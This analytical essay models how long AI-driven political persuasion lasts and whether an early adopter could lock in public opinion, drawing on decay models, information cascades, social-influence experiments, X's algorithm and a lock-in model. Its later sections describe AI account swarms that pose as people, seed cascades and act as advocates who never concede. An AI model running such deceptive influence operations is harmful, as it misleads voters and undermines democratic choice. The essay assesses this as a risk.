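Face-to-face conversation can change opinions for months. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in Miami in which 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters at their doors. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked some voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people had similar experiences, a method called deep canvassing. They talked to the other voters about recycling. The first group became more favourable to transgender people, and the effect was still present three months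 later.

Chatbots did poorly with deep canvassing in the 2025 British experiments, but those experiments compared methods by their immediate effect. The method that changes opinions most in ten minutes may not be the one whose effect lasts longest. The reply-picking method has the same weakness, because it selects replies for how much they change beliefs during the conversation. A campaign that wanted lasting change would have to train it on answers collected months later, and wait months for each round of data.

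There is a little evidence that people hold on to arguments better when they produce them themselves. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some participants argued for the side they opposed while an AI defended their real view. Their attitudes changed little at the time, but they may later have become better at taking the other side's perspective. This effect seemed to last longer than the quick softening of attitudes among participants who had an AI argue against them. The longitudinal sample was small and the analysis exploratory, so this is only a hypothesis to test.

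The September 2026 follow-up doesn't fit well with the idea that persuasion lasts longer when it relies on stories, values and open questions. In 71% of the human conversations in the original experiments, persuaders said they had relied more on these than on facts, yet the average effect of the human persuaders was undetectable months later. They were typing to strangers about policies the strangers may not have cared about, while the Miami canvassers talked in person, on the doorstep, about something personal. Any of these differences could explain why only the canvassers' effect lasted.

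### How fast a lead would shrink

A simple model helps to connect these measurements with an early adopter's head start. All the results below are illustrations, since the model leaves out nearly everything about a real election. Let L be the early adopter's lead in opinion, in percentage points of agreement averaged over the whole electorate, and let t be time in months. Then:

dL/dt = g − δL

Here g is the net monthly gain, or what the early adopter's messages add each month minus what rivals' messages take away, and δ (delta) is the decay rate, which determines how quickly people drift back to their old views. The solution, starting from a lead of L₀, is:

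L(t) = g/δ + (L₀ − g/δ) · e^(−δt)

If the early adopter stops, or if rivals with equal tools cancel out its messages, g is zero and the remaining lead is L₀ · e^(−δt). The follow-up gives a rough value for δ. If AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months at a constant rate, then δ = ln(12.9/1.9)/10, or about 0.19 per month. The half-life is ln(2)/δ, or about 3.6 months. At that rate, a 10-point lead would shrink to about 1 point within a year.

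If g is above zero, the lead grows until it reaches g/δ, where people drift back as fast as the campaign persuades new ones. The campaign in an earlier section held serious conversations with 2% of voters a month. At 12.9 points per conversation, it would gain about 0.26 points a month across the electorate, and its lead would never exceed about 1.3 points. To hold a 10-point lead, it would need to gain 1.9 points a month, which means talking with about one voter in seven every month. In 2026, texting firms got one or two conversations from every hundred texts.

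The constant rate of decay is almost certainly wrong. It implies that 83% of an effect should remain after one month, but the studies of political opinion found between a third and a half. Decay must therefore be fast at first and slower later. If about 40% remains after one month and 14% after ten, the half-life is around three weeks during the first month and around six months after that. These figures combine studies that used different models and questions, because no study has measured the same people's political opinions at both one month and ten.

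There are good reasons to expect changes of opinion to fade quickly at first and then slowly. People soon forget some of what they take from a conversation, such as a statistic, but keep other things, such as a new impression of a policy. People also differ in how long they hold a new view. If half of them return to their old view within days and the other half keep the new one for a year, the average change shrinks steeply until the first half have gone back, and then slowly. If some people reported a change partly out of politeness towards the researchers, that part of the effect would also disappear early.

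If 60% of the effect halves every week and the other 40% halves every six and a half months, 39% remains after one month and 14% after ten, close to what the studies found. The table shows how a 10-point lead shrinks under both assumptions.

| Months since the last conversation | Lead with constant decay (points) | Lead with fast, then slow decay (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
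| 6 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two versions agree after a year because both fit the same ten-month figure, but they imply different timing for a campaign. With constant decay, a conversation three months before the vote keeps more than half its effect. With fast early decay, it keeps less than a third, so a campaign with a short lead should save its conversations for the last few days. Because decay then slows, a campaign that doesn't wait until those days would lose little more by starting months earlier still.

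### Talking to the same people again

All of these measurements follow one conversation, or at most a few. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects, and they think AI's real influence may depend on how often people talk to it. A second conversation might add less than the first because the listener has already heard the best arguments, or it might add more if people come to trust a chatbot they know.

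*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a test, a project called Talk2AI. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with the same chatbot on the same topic, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100 and said how much the chatbot had changed their views.

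Most people who began with strong convictions still had them after the fourth week. Participants' answers typically moved by about 10 points or less between weeks, and rarely from one end of the scale to the other. Participants were more willing to say that the chatbot had influenced them than to give up their original position. Those who trusted AI more reported more influence.

This is weak evidence against compounding, and the study's design does not justify the "only" in its title. The study had no group that talked with a chatbot only once, or about something else, so it cannot separate the effect of repetition from ordinary variation. It relied on self-reports and did not follow up with participants later. For the first three rounds of each conversation, it also offered participants ready-made replies that challenged the chatbot's claims, something few campaigns would do.

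The study shows how hard it is to keep people coming back. Of the 2,545 people the researchers initially invited through a survey panel, 814 completed all four conversations. A campaign without a panel to draw on would probably do worse, while a company whose assistant people already use for work or homework wouldn't have to invite them at all. Carrillo and colleagues also cite research in which people who had relied on AI advice before were more likely to rely on it again. That favours Beth Barnes's companion program over a campaign's text messages.

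If the effects of repeated conversations simply add up, a lead built over a long time should last longer than one of the same size gained in a single burst. The next table assumes that an early adopter gains 1 point a month across the electorate until rivals catch up, and nothing afterwards. The monthly gain is a generous assumption, since it requires successful conversations with about 8% of voters every month.

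| Lead time | Decay | Lead when rivals catch up (points) | One year later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | constant | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 months | fast, then slow | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 24 months | constant | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 24 months | fast, then slow | 3.7 | 1.0 |

In the last row, about a quarter of the lead is left after a year, compared with about a tenth of a lead won all at once. By the time rivals catch up, most of the conversations are many months old and their short-lived effects have worn off, so nearly all of the remaining lead fades slowly. A longer lead time helps in two ways, but what remains is still only 1 point, and it keeps halving every six and a half months.

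### Beliefs that lasted for decades

Some political beliefs have lasted far longer than this model allows. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006, half a century after the Nazi regime ended. Germans who had grown up under it were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. The share who gave extreme answers to a series of questions about Jews was two to three times as high as in the population overall. Old age can't explain this, since people born earlier were less anti-Semitic.

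In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared the views of East and West Germans after reunification. The two groups had lived under different economic systems for 45 years, for reasons unrelated to their own preferences. East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide for people's financial security, even after the researchers accounted for differences in income and other economic interests. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, but the researchers calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

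*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) isolates the effect of teaching more cleanly. China introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools between 2004 and 2010, and provinces switched in different years. The researchers surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the new books with those who had just missed them. Students taught from the new books had more positive views of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The researchers found less evidence that the students' behaviour had changed. The students had left school only a few years earlier, so the study doesn't show whether these views will last for decades.

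Schooling involves more exposure than a chatbot experiment, but that alone cannot explain beliefs that last for fifty years. In the two-speed model, even a lead built up over decades would shrink by more than 99% within five years of the last conversation. For an early belief to remain strong half a century later, people must also return to other views far more slowly than after talking with a chatbot. In the model's terms, schooling must have lowered δ as well as raised g.

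Age may affect how long changed opinions last. In Voigtländer and Voth's data, Nazi propaganda most affected people who were children and teenagers under the regime, and it seems to have had less effect on those who were already adults. Children have few existing opinions to return to. In the East German results, however, attitudes differed most among older people who had spent both their childhoods and much of their working lives under communism. Their attitudes may have come as much from their own experience of the system, through their jobs, pensions and neighbours, as from what they had been taught.

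The effect of Nazi indoctrination on children also depended on what the people around them believed. It was most effective in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, where a child would probably have heard the same ideas at home. The regime also controlled the radio, the press and the youth organisations, so few young people would have met anyone willing to argue the opposite case in public. By contrast, voters who talk with a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes then go back to friends, newspapers and other chatbots that had no part in the conversation.

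The Chinese study suggests that a government can shift students' views without changing everything at once. Students with the old and new textbooks lived under the same party and read the same censored press, yet the new textbook still changed their views. An AI tutor that a child uses every day is more like that textbook than like a campaign's text messages. It has a teacher's authority, and it works with pupils for years, before they have settled political views. But the textbook was compulsory, the exams tested it, and no other textbook was available. A tutor that parents can replace at the end of the month would have to keep its pupils to have a comparable effect.

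## How early opinions shape later ones

The decay rates measured so far describe people who talked with a persuader themselves, but those people also talk to others. If a voter changes her mind in March and convinces her brother in April, he may keep the new view after she returns to her old one. An early adopter's influence could therefore outlast its direct effect on the people it contacted, depending on how people copy one another and whom they keep listening to.

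### Copying choices that everyone can see

In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who learn from one another can all make the same mistake. In what they called an information cascade, other people's earlier choices outweigh what a newcomer knows privately, so the newcomer copies them.

Suppose people decide one after another whether a proposed law would work, and they all want to be right. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can also see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

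The first person follows their own evidence, so the second can work out what that evidence was. If the second person's evidence agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and leave the second person undecided. In this version, an undecided person follows their own evidence. The first two choices therefore reveal both people's evidence.

If the first two people's choices differ, the third person learns nothing from them and is in the same position as the first. If they match, the third person sees two pieces of evidence on one side and has at most one on the other, so they copy the first two whatever their own evidence suggests. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third choice and copy too, as does everyone after them.

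The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise, the process starts again. The chance that the crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155, or about 16%

Someone deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying does help. But if everybody published their evidence, a large crowd would almost never be wrong. Copying also starts quickly, with only about a 1% chance that nobody has begun copying after ten people have decided.

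The exact risk depends on how undecided people choose. If they toss a coin, the formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, implies that the crowd will be wrong about 25% of the time. The second person's choice then reveals less about their evidence, but the third person still copies the first two if they made the same choice.

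An early adopter that wants people to choose the wrong answer only needs to secure the first two choices. The table uses the version in which undecided people follow their own evidence.

| Choices the early adopter secures | Chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The first | 41% |
| The first two | 100% |

If only the first choice is secured, the second person has misleading evidence 30% of the time and gives the wrong option its lead of two. In the other 70% of cases, the first two choices cancel out and the crowd has its usual 16% chance of going wrong. The overall chance that the crowd goes wrong is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%.

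These figures assume that later people believe the first choices were genuine. If they knew that someone had paid for those choices, they would ignore them and start afresh.

In a model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, one choice by a "fashion leader", someone people think knows slightly more than they do, is enough to make everyone else copy it immediately. The ancient Sanhedrin, the Hebrew high court, guarded against this by having judges vote in inverse order of seniority, so that the junior judges could not follow the senior ones. An early adopter would want the opposite order, with its best-known supporter speaking first.

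American presidential primaries resemble the model more than most elections do, because states vote in turn and voters can see the earlier results. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research finding that John Kerry's early victories over Howard Dean in 2004 gave him momentum in later states. A short lead over rivals in using advanced AI could therefore matter more before the first primaries than at most other times.

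### Why one new fact can change a crowd's mind

A crowd that has settled in this way is easier to sway than its size suggests. A thousand people may have made the same choice, but everyone after the second was copying, so their choices reflect only two people's private information.

Suppose the crowd is wrong, and a newspaper then reports a fact that points to the right answer and is as reliable as one person's private evidence. The fact cancels half of the crowd's lead. If the next person's private evidence also points to the right answer, it now balances the rest of the lead, and they follow their own evidence. After the report, the chance that the crowd ends up on the right answer is 0.7 × 0.845, or about 59%. A second such fact would cancel the rest of the lead and raise the chance to about 84%, the same as if nobody had yet chosen.

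A rival can therefore reverse a cascade without persuading each of the thousand people separately, but it needs a fact that people believe and can all see. If people learn the fact only through private conversations, those who decide later cannot be sure what the others know.

The mere possibility that circumstances have changed can lead a crowd to reverse its choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the right answer has changed. The next person goes back to their own evidence, and the crowd reverses its choice about 9% of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

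Cascades are less fragile when people conform because they fear disapproval. A voter who keeps quiet to avoid an argument with her neighbours will not necessarily speak up because a newspaper has proved them wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that behaviour is much more stable in models where people are penalised for standing out. An early adopter would therefore gain more lasting influence by making disagreement embarrassing than by making its own position look well informed.

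The model also assumes that everyone wants the same outcome, which leaves out much of what divides voters. A voter who opposes a party's aims has little reason to copy its supporters. Cascades fit questions of competence or fact better, such as which of several little-known candidates could win.

### Averaging the opinions of others

Opinions also come in degrees, and people may move only part of the way towards those around them. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple version of this in 1974. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

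xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through a chain of acquaintances, their opinions normally converge on the same average of the starting opinions, weighted by each person's overall influence.

Suppose 1,000 people with equal influence all start at 50 on a 0-to-100 scale, and an early adopter moves 100 of them to 70. The average rises to 52, and everybody eventually settles there. If those 100 people held half of all the influence, everybody would settle at 60.

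In the first case, the 100 people who were persuaded fall from 70 to 52 because 90% of the effect spreads to the other 900. A researcher who questioned only those 100 would wrongly conclude that this part of the effect had disappeared. The follow-up studies of AI persuasion could not have detected such a spread, because their participants were scattered among millions of other people. It may not have happened in those studies, since forgetting would produce the same fall without changing anyone else's opinion.

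In DeGroot's model, early and late pushes both have permanent effects. If, a year later, a rival moved the same 100 people down by 20 points, everyone would end up back at 50. The early adopter therefore benefits permanently only if its rivals never respond.

### Advocates who never change their minds

Real societies don't converge on one opinion, partly because some people and organisations never change theirs. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models ordinary people who meet others at random and move partway towards their views, alongside advocates who never change their own. These advocates could be parties, media outlets or opinion leaders.

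When there are advocates on both sides, the starting opinions of ordinary people eventually stop mattering. Their long-run average opinion depends on the advocates and on who listens to whom.

The simplest case is a society in which everyone meets everyone else equally often. Suppose 300 advocates always give a policy 100 out of 100 and another 100 advocates always give it 0. Meetings between ordinary people have no effect on their average opinion, m, since on balance they pull each other up as much as down. It stops changing when the two groups of advocates pull equally hard:

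300 × (100 − m) = 100 × m, so m = 75

Average support settles at 75%, whether it began at 10% or 90%. If the other side also recruits 300 advocates, average support returns to 50% and the early lead disappears.

How long this takes depends on how often people meet an advocate. The next table assumes that each ordinary person has one conversation a day and moves a tenth of the way towards the other person's view.

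| Ordinary people | Advocates for and against | Long-run support | Time to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 and 100 | 75% | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 300 and 300 | 50% | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 | 300 and 100 | 75% | 47 years |

In the smaller society, an early adopter that had raised support to 75% would have a 25-point lead when its rival matched its number of advocates. A year later, about 3 points would be left. In the larger society, a lead would last for decades, but the early adopter would need decades to build it with so few advocates. It could build a lasting lead faster only if it had many advocates at first and both sides later had few.

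Advocates' influence depends on their position in the social network as well as their number. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two ordinary people in a line between two opposing advocates. Over time, each ordinary person's opinion averages two-thirds of the way from the farther advocate's opinion to the nearer one's. A rival with as many advocates can therefore remain at a disadvantage if fewer people listen to them. This makes established links with an audience more valuable than having changed people's opinions early.

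Individual opinions never settle in this model, even when the averages do. Someone who hears from two opposing advocates equally often, in random order, and moves halfway towards whichever one they hear, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale at a given moment. The result of a vote could therefore depend partly on whom people happened to talk to last.

### Experiments with early popularity

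Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a music website to test how much people copy one another. Their 2006 paper, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, describes two experiments in which 14,341 participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

The researchers showed some participants only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with no downloads. If popularity depended only on quality, the same songs should have succeeded in every world.

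Different songs did well in different worlds, and in all eight worlds the most popular songs had a bigger lead than the most popular songs among participants who could not see download counts. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity, than in the first, which arranged them at random in a grid.

A song's quality limited how much early luck could affect its success. The songs that people liked most without seeing the counts rarely did very badly, and those they liked least rarely did very well. For the rest, almost any result was possible. This suggests that an early adopter has more to gain when voters see little difference between the options.

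Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false popularity directly in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 people. They reversed the true popularity ranking of a set of songs and showed it to new participants. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with their false rank. But the market as a whole did not come to match the reversed ranking, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

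These participants were choosing free songs by unfamiliar bands. Few had any reason to defend an earlier choice, and nobody was campaigning for the other songs. Both conditions probably made copying others easier than it would be in politics. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger outside their experiment, where people discuss their choices and companies advertise.

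### How long a false start lasts

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe an experiment on a working news website where readers voted comments up or down. They secretly gave randomly chosen comments a single extra vote. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

A false positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. These are relative changes, so a comment that would otherwise have scored 8 would have ended with about 10. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the effect persisted over the five months.

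Readers in the study corrected false negative votes on comments, so an early adopter might gain more by making its own candidate look popular than by making an opponent look unpopular. But voting on a comment takes a second and doesn't commit the reader to anything, and the study measured only clicks, which may not reflect what readers believed.

*Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, 2014) tested the effects of early success in more varied settings. The researchers worked with four online communities: the fundraising site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy, 2014). They gave some randomly chosen people or projects an unearned early success, then compared their later success with that of the others.

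Early success generally led to more success, but larger initial boosts did not produce larger later gains, according to Stony Brook University, where van de Rijt worked. This limits how much an early adopter can gain by spending more, and a rival may need only a modest start to get much of the same benefit.

The petitions are the closest of the four to politics. Among those given 12 extra signatures, 66% attracted at least one more, compared with 52% of those given none. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how fast the two groups gained signatures.

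Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues thought the first experiment, with 200 petitions, might have been too small, so they repeated it with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. This time, petitions that started with more signatures attracted more new ones, but the effect was small. They concluded that visible popularity may play only a minor role in whether collective action succeeds.

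*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) describes how the 2014 effects developed. Across the four sites, an unearned success multiplied the later rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups are equally persuasive, but one gets an early boost and gains 120 supporters a month while the other gains 100. After two years, the boosted group is 480 supporters ahead. If the other group then receives an equal boost, both gain 120 a month and the gap stops growing, but the group boosted first keeps its 480 extra supporters unless they leave. It would have a lasting advantage even though it would be no better at persuading people than its rival.

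None of these experiments followed competing political movements for years. They provide good evidence that early popularity attracts some later support, but much weaker evidence that that popularity would survive a determined opponent.

### The accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow

Recent evidence from the social media platform X suggests that early exposure can also change whom people listen to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The other used an algorithm to reorder posts and add some from accounts they did not follow.

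The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They compared participants who had to switch feeds with similar users who kept their old one. The table shows the effects of switching. The first row shows the effect on a score for how much participants shared Republican priorities, and the other rows are in percentage points of participants.

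| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Three times as many participants had started with the algorithm on as with it off, so a small sample does not explain why switching it off had no significant effects.

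Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users who were new to it began to follow them. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts. In the feed without the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for these users than for users who had never switched.

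Someone who follows an activist keeps receiving messages after the original persuasion effort ends, so the net monthly gain in the decay model, g, can stay above zero. A campaign could achieve the same effect by asking people to subscribe to a newsletter or follow a candidate after its chatbot has persuaded them.

But the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people, and those who had chosen the feed without it may have been different from the start. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences, such as personality, could explain part of the contrast. They also did not measure whether the new opinions lasted beyond the seven weeks.

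The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm also didn't affect which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Roland Hodler works, suggests in its summary that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. If so, seven weeks would be too short to show whether the algorithm can change party loyalty.

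The study explains why an earlier experiment may have underestimated the influence of feeds. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. If those users were already following accounts that the algorithm had recommended, the experiment came too late to measure the algorithm's initial effect.

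The early adopter here would be the company that runs the feed. The experiment doesn't show that X intended to influence anyone's politics. Gauthier and colleagues cite research finding that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. A feed designed to keep people's attention could have the same effect as one designed to persuade them.

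A rival can try to win followers too, because people can follow more than one account. But it has to get their attention first, and the platform decides how often its posts appear to people who don't yet follow it.

### Swarms of AI accounts

A persuader without its own platform could try to surround its audience with fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that imitate human social behaviour, work together and adapt to the people around them. Its authors include researchers who have measured AI persuasion, such as David Rand and Gordon Pennycook.

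The article is a warning and does not measure such a swarm's effect on public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues write that the ultimate impact of swarms "is not predetermined". The models and experiments above give some idea of what it would depend on.

A swarm of AI-run accounts could supply the first visible choices in an information cascade, or the first positive votes on a comment. This would work best while people still assumed that each account belonged to a different person. Once they suspected otherwise, they might give a thousand matching posts no more weight than one person's opinion.

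AI accounts could also act as fixed advocates, since their operator can instruct them never to concede. Suppose 200 of the 300 advocates in the earlier example are AI accounts, while the other 100 advocates and all 100 opponents are people. If ordinary users trust the AI accounts as much as they trust people, long-run support is 75%. If they give each AI account a tenth of the weight they give a person, the 200 accounts count as 20, and support is 120 / 220, or about 55%. Accounts that no ordinary user reads would add nothing, and almost no ordinary users read the China-linked accounts in the 2026 midterms.

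The platform might also find and delete the accounts. In the averaging model, support would then gradually return to 50%. It might not return all the way if the swarm had led people to follow real activists, because those activists would still be in their feeds.

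## What happens when rivals have the same tools

Most persuasion experiments expose people to only one persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that real decisions about laws and investment usually involve rivals competing for the same people's support. Once those rivals have equal tools, they can try to win back everyone the early adopter has persuaded, but they will do so only if the result is worth the cost. Kunievsky's December 2025 model describes when it is.

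### One elite in power

In each term of office, the government in the model either adopts a policy, such as a carbon tax, or does not. A share p of the public supports the tax. The majority's view becomes law, and if support is exactly 50%, whoever governs can choose. The people in power, whom Kunievsky calls an elite, gain a benefit H whenever they get the outcome they want, but what they want can change with circumstances. An elite that favours the tax in a boom may oppose it in a recession.

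Before the decision, the elite can pay to move support from p to a new level, p′. The cost, c(p′ − p), depends only on the size of the change, not its direction, and each further point of change costs more than the last.

Suppose H is 1 and moving support by x costs kx², where a better persuasion tool means a smaller k. If k is 10, moving support by 10 percentage points (x = 0.1) costs 0.1, and moving it by 20 points costs 0.4.

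Suppose that one elite governs permanently, and 70% of the public supports a tax the elite opposes. The elite spends 0.4 to bring support down to 50% and gains 1 by blocking the tax. It can then choose either outcome in every later term without any more persuasion. Kunievsky proves that a lone elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50%, because an evenly divided public takes the least persuasion to steer when circumstances change.

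### Two elites that take turns

If two elites alternate in power and always want opposite outcomes, an even split in public opinion becomes less attractive to the first, because the second can choose its own policy without effort when its turn comes. The first may therefore prefer to leave opinion so one-sided that the second won't make the effort to overturn it.

The rival gains H from overturning the majority, so it will pay no more than H to do it. Let D be the distance that costs exactly that much:

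c(D) = H

If support is at ½ + D or higher, or at ½ − D or lower, bringing it back to half would cost the rival at least as much as the rival would gain. These two ranges are the "semi-lock" regions. If moving support by x costs kx² and H = 1, then D is 1/√k.

| k | D (percentage points) | Lowest safe majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60% |
| 25 | 20 | 70% |
| 10 | 32 | 82% |
| 4 | 50 | 100% |
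| Below 4 | More than 50 | None |

When k is 4, only a unanimous public is safe. When it is lower, the rival would profit from overturning even unanimity.

A semi-lock locks in what the public supports, but the elite that built it may change its mind. If a recession turns that elite against the carbon tax, the majority locked into supporting the tax helps the rival. An elite must therefore weigh the effort of building the lock against the chance that it will still want the same policy later.

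With equal costs and only two terms, building a lock from an even split is never worthwhile, because it costs 1 and yields a benefit of less than 1 in the following term. But suppose that k is 10 and the first elite wants a policy that 60% of people already support. Building the lock by raising support to 82% would cost about 0.47. If there is an 80% chance that the elite will want the same policy next term, and it values next term's benefits at 90% of this term's, the lock is worth 0.72. Under these assumptions, building the lock would be worthwhile whenever initial support is above about 55%. An early gain of a few points could therefore determine whether an elite tries to lock opinion in.

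Kunievsky derives the semi-lock from this two-term version, in which the rival moves last. For a long horizon, Kunievsky uses computer calculations covering 600 terms. When persuasion is expensive, there are large ranges of opinion that neither elite tries to change. When it is cheap for both, support moves to an even split, because neither elite can put opinion beyond the other's reach. Each new government can then replace its predecessor's policy. In this model, giving both elites good persuasion tools prevents lock-in but makes policy less stable.

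### When one side can persuade more cheaply

The paper gives both elites the same cost of persuasion, so it doesn't describe an early adopter. The rest of this calculation goes beyond the paper.

Suppose the leader uses AI and has a k of 2, while its rival relies on people and has a k of 10. Starting from an even split, the leader raises support to 82% at a cost of 2 × 0.316², or about 0.2. Reversing this would cost the rival 10 × 0.316², or about 1. The rival would gain no more than that, so it leaves opinion where it is.

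Once the rival also has a k of 2, it can reverse the change for 0.2 and gain 1. The lock then lasts only until the rival's next term. The leader could have made it sturdier by pushing support higher:

| Majority the leader builds | Cost to the leader | The lock holds while the rival's k is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.20 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 4 |

A larger majority survives a rival that has partly caught up, but none survives a rival with an equal tool.

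Both versions assume that opinions stay changed once someone has shifted them. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If a majority of 82% faded similarly, it would fall to about 54%, and a rival without AI could then overturn it at a cost of about 0.02. This is only a rough illustration, because the experiments measured agreement and the model is based on numbers of supporters. But it suggests that the leader would have to keep paying to maintain its lock even before the rival caught up.

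Other assumptions probably make the lock stronger than it would be in practice. One is that only the elite in office persuades anyone, so the opposition never responds during the other side's term. Another is that both elites value the policy equally. With a k of 10, a rival that valued it more than two and a half times as much would overturn even unanimous public opinion.

One assumption, by contrast, may understate the leader's advantage. In the model, the elites take turns in power whatever the public thinks, so an 82% majority doesn't keep anyone in office. In a real democracy, a leader with that majority might well still be in office when its rival got the tool.

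In the model, every position is also equally easy to argue for. Moving the public from 50% to 82% is equally hard whether the claim is true or false, appealing or repellent. If that assumption is wrong, one side will have an advantage even when both have the same tools.

### Opposing messages weeks apart

Long before chatbots could argue, political scientists tested what happens when people hear both sides of an argument. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied "frames", arguments that draw attention to one aspect of an issue. Some participants read that limits on urban sprawl would preserve open space, and later that the limits would make housing more expensive. Others read the arguments in the opposite order.

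When people hear two equally strong frames together, the frames tend to cancel out. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, most people who read the frames days or weeks apart followed the one they had read last. The exceptions were people who had formed strong opinions after the first frame.

A 1959 experiment by the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell helps to explain this. They gave people the two sides of a court case to read. When people read the sides a week apart and gave their verdict right after the second, the second side had the advantage, because they had partly forgotten the first. When people read the sides one right after the other and gave their verdict a week later, the first side did better.

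These results suggest that an early adopter would lose its advantage as soon as a rival with an equal tool replied. But the participants had heard little or nothing about the issue between the two messages. In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) tested what happens when people hear more about an issue between messages.

The researchers asked 547 students and local adults to take part in four weekly sessions. In the first and last sessions, most participants read news articles about whether the government should provide health insurance for everyone. The articles in favour stressed inequality, and those against stressed cost. In an earlier test, readers had rated the two arguments about equally effective.

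In the second and third sessions, one group of participants read nothing about health care. Another group read eight more articles that repeated the argument they had seen first. A third could choose from 35 articles on many subjects, or read nothing.

The table shows average support for government insurance on a seven-point scale after the first and last sessions. In the control group, which read nothing about health care, support stayed at about 4.9.

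| Middle two sessions | Read "for" first, "against" last | Read "against" first, "for" last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on health care | 5.43 → 4.47 | 3.75 → 5.35 |
| First argument repeated | 5.63 → 5.40 | 3.50 → 3.82 |
| Free choice of articles | 5.56 → 5.19 | 3.74 → 3.95 |

The last argument had more influence when nothing came between the two, but the first had more influence when there was repetition or people could choose what to read. Among people who chose their own articles, the two groups were 1.82 points apart after the first session and still 1.24 points apart after the opposing argument. The evidence is weaker for people who read the argument in favour first, since their final score of 5.19 was not reliably higher than the control group's.

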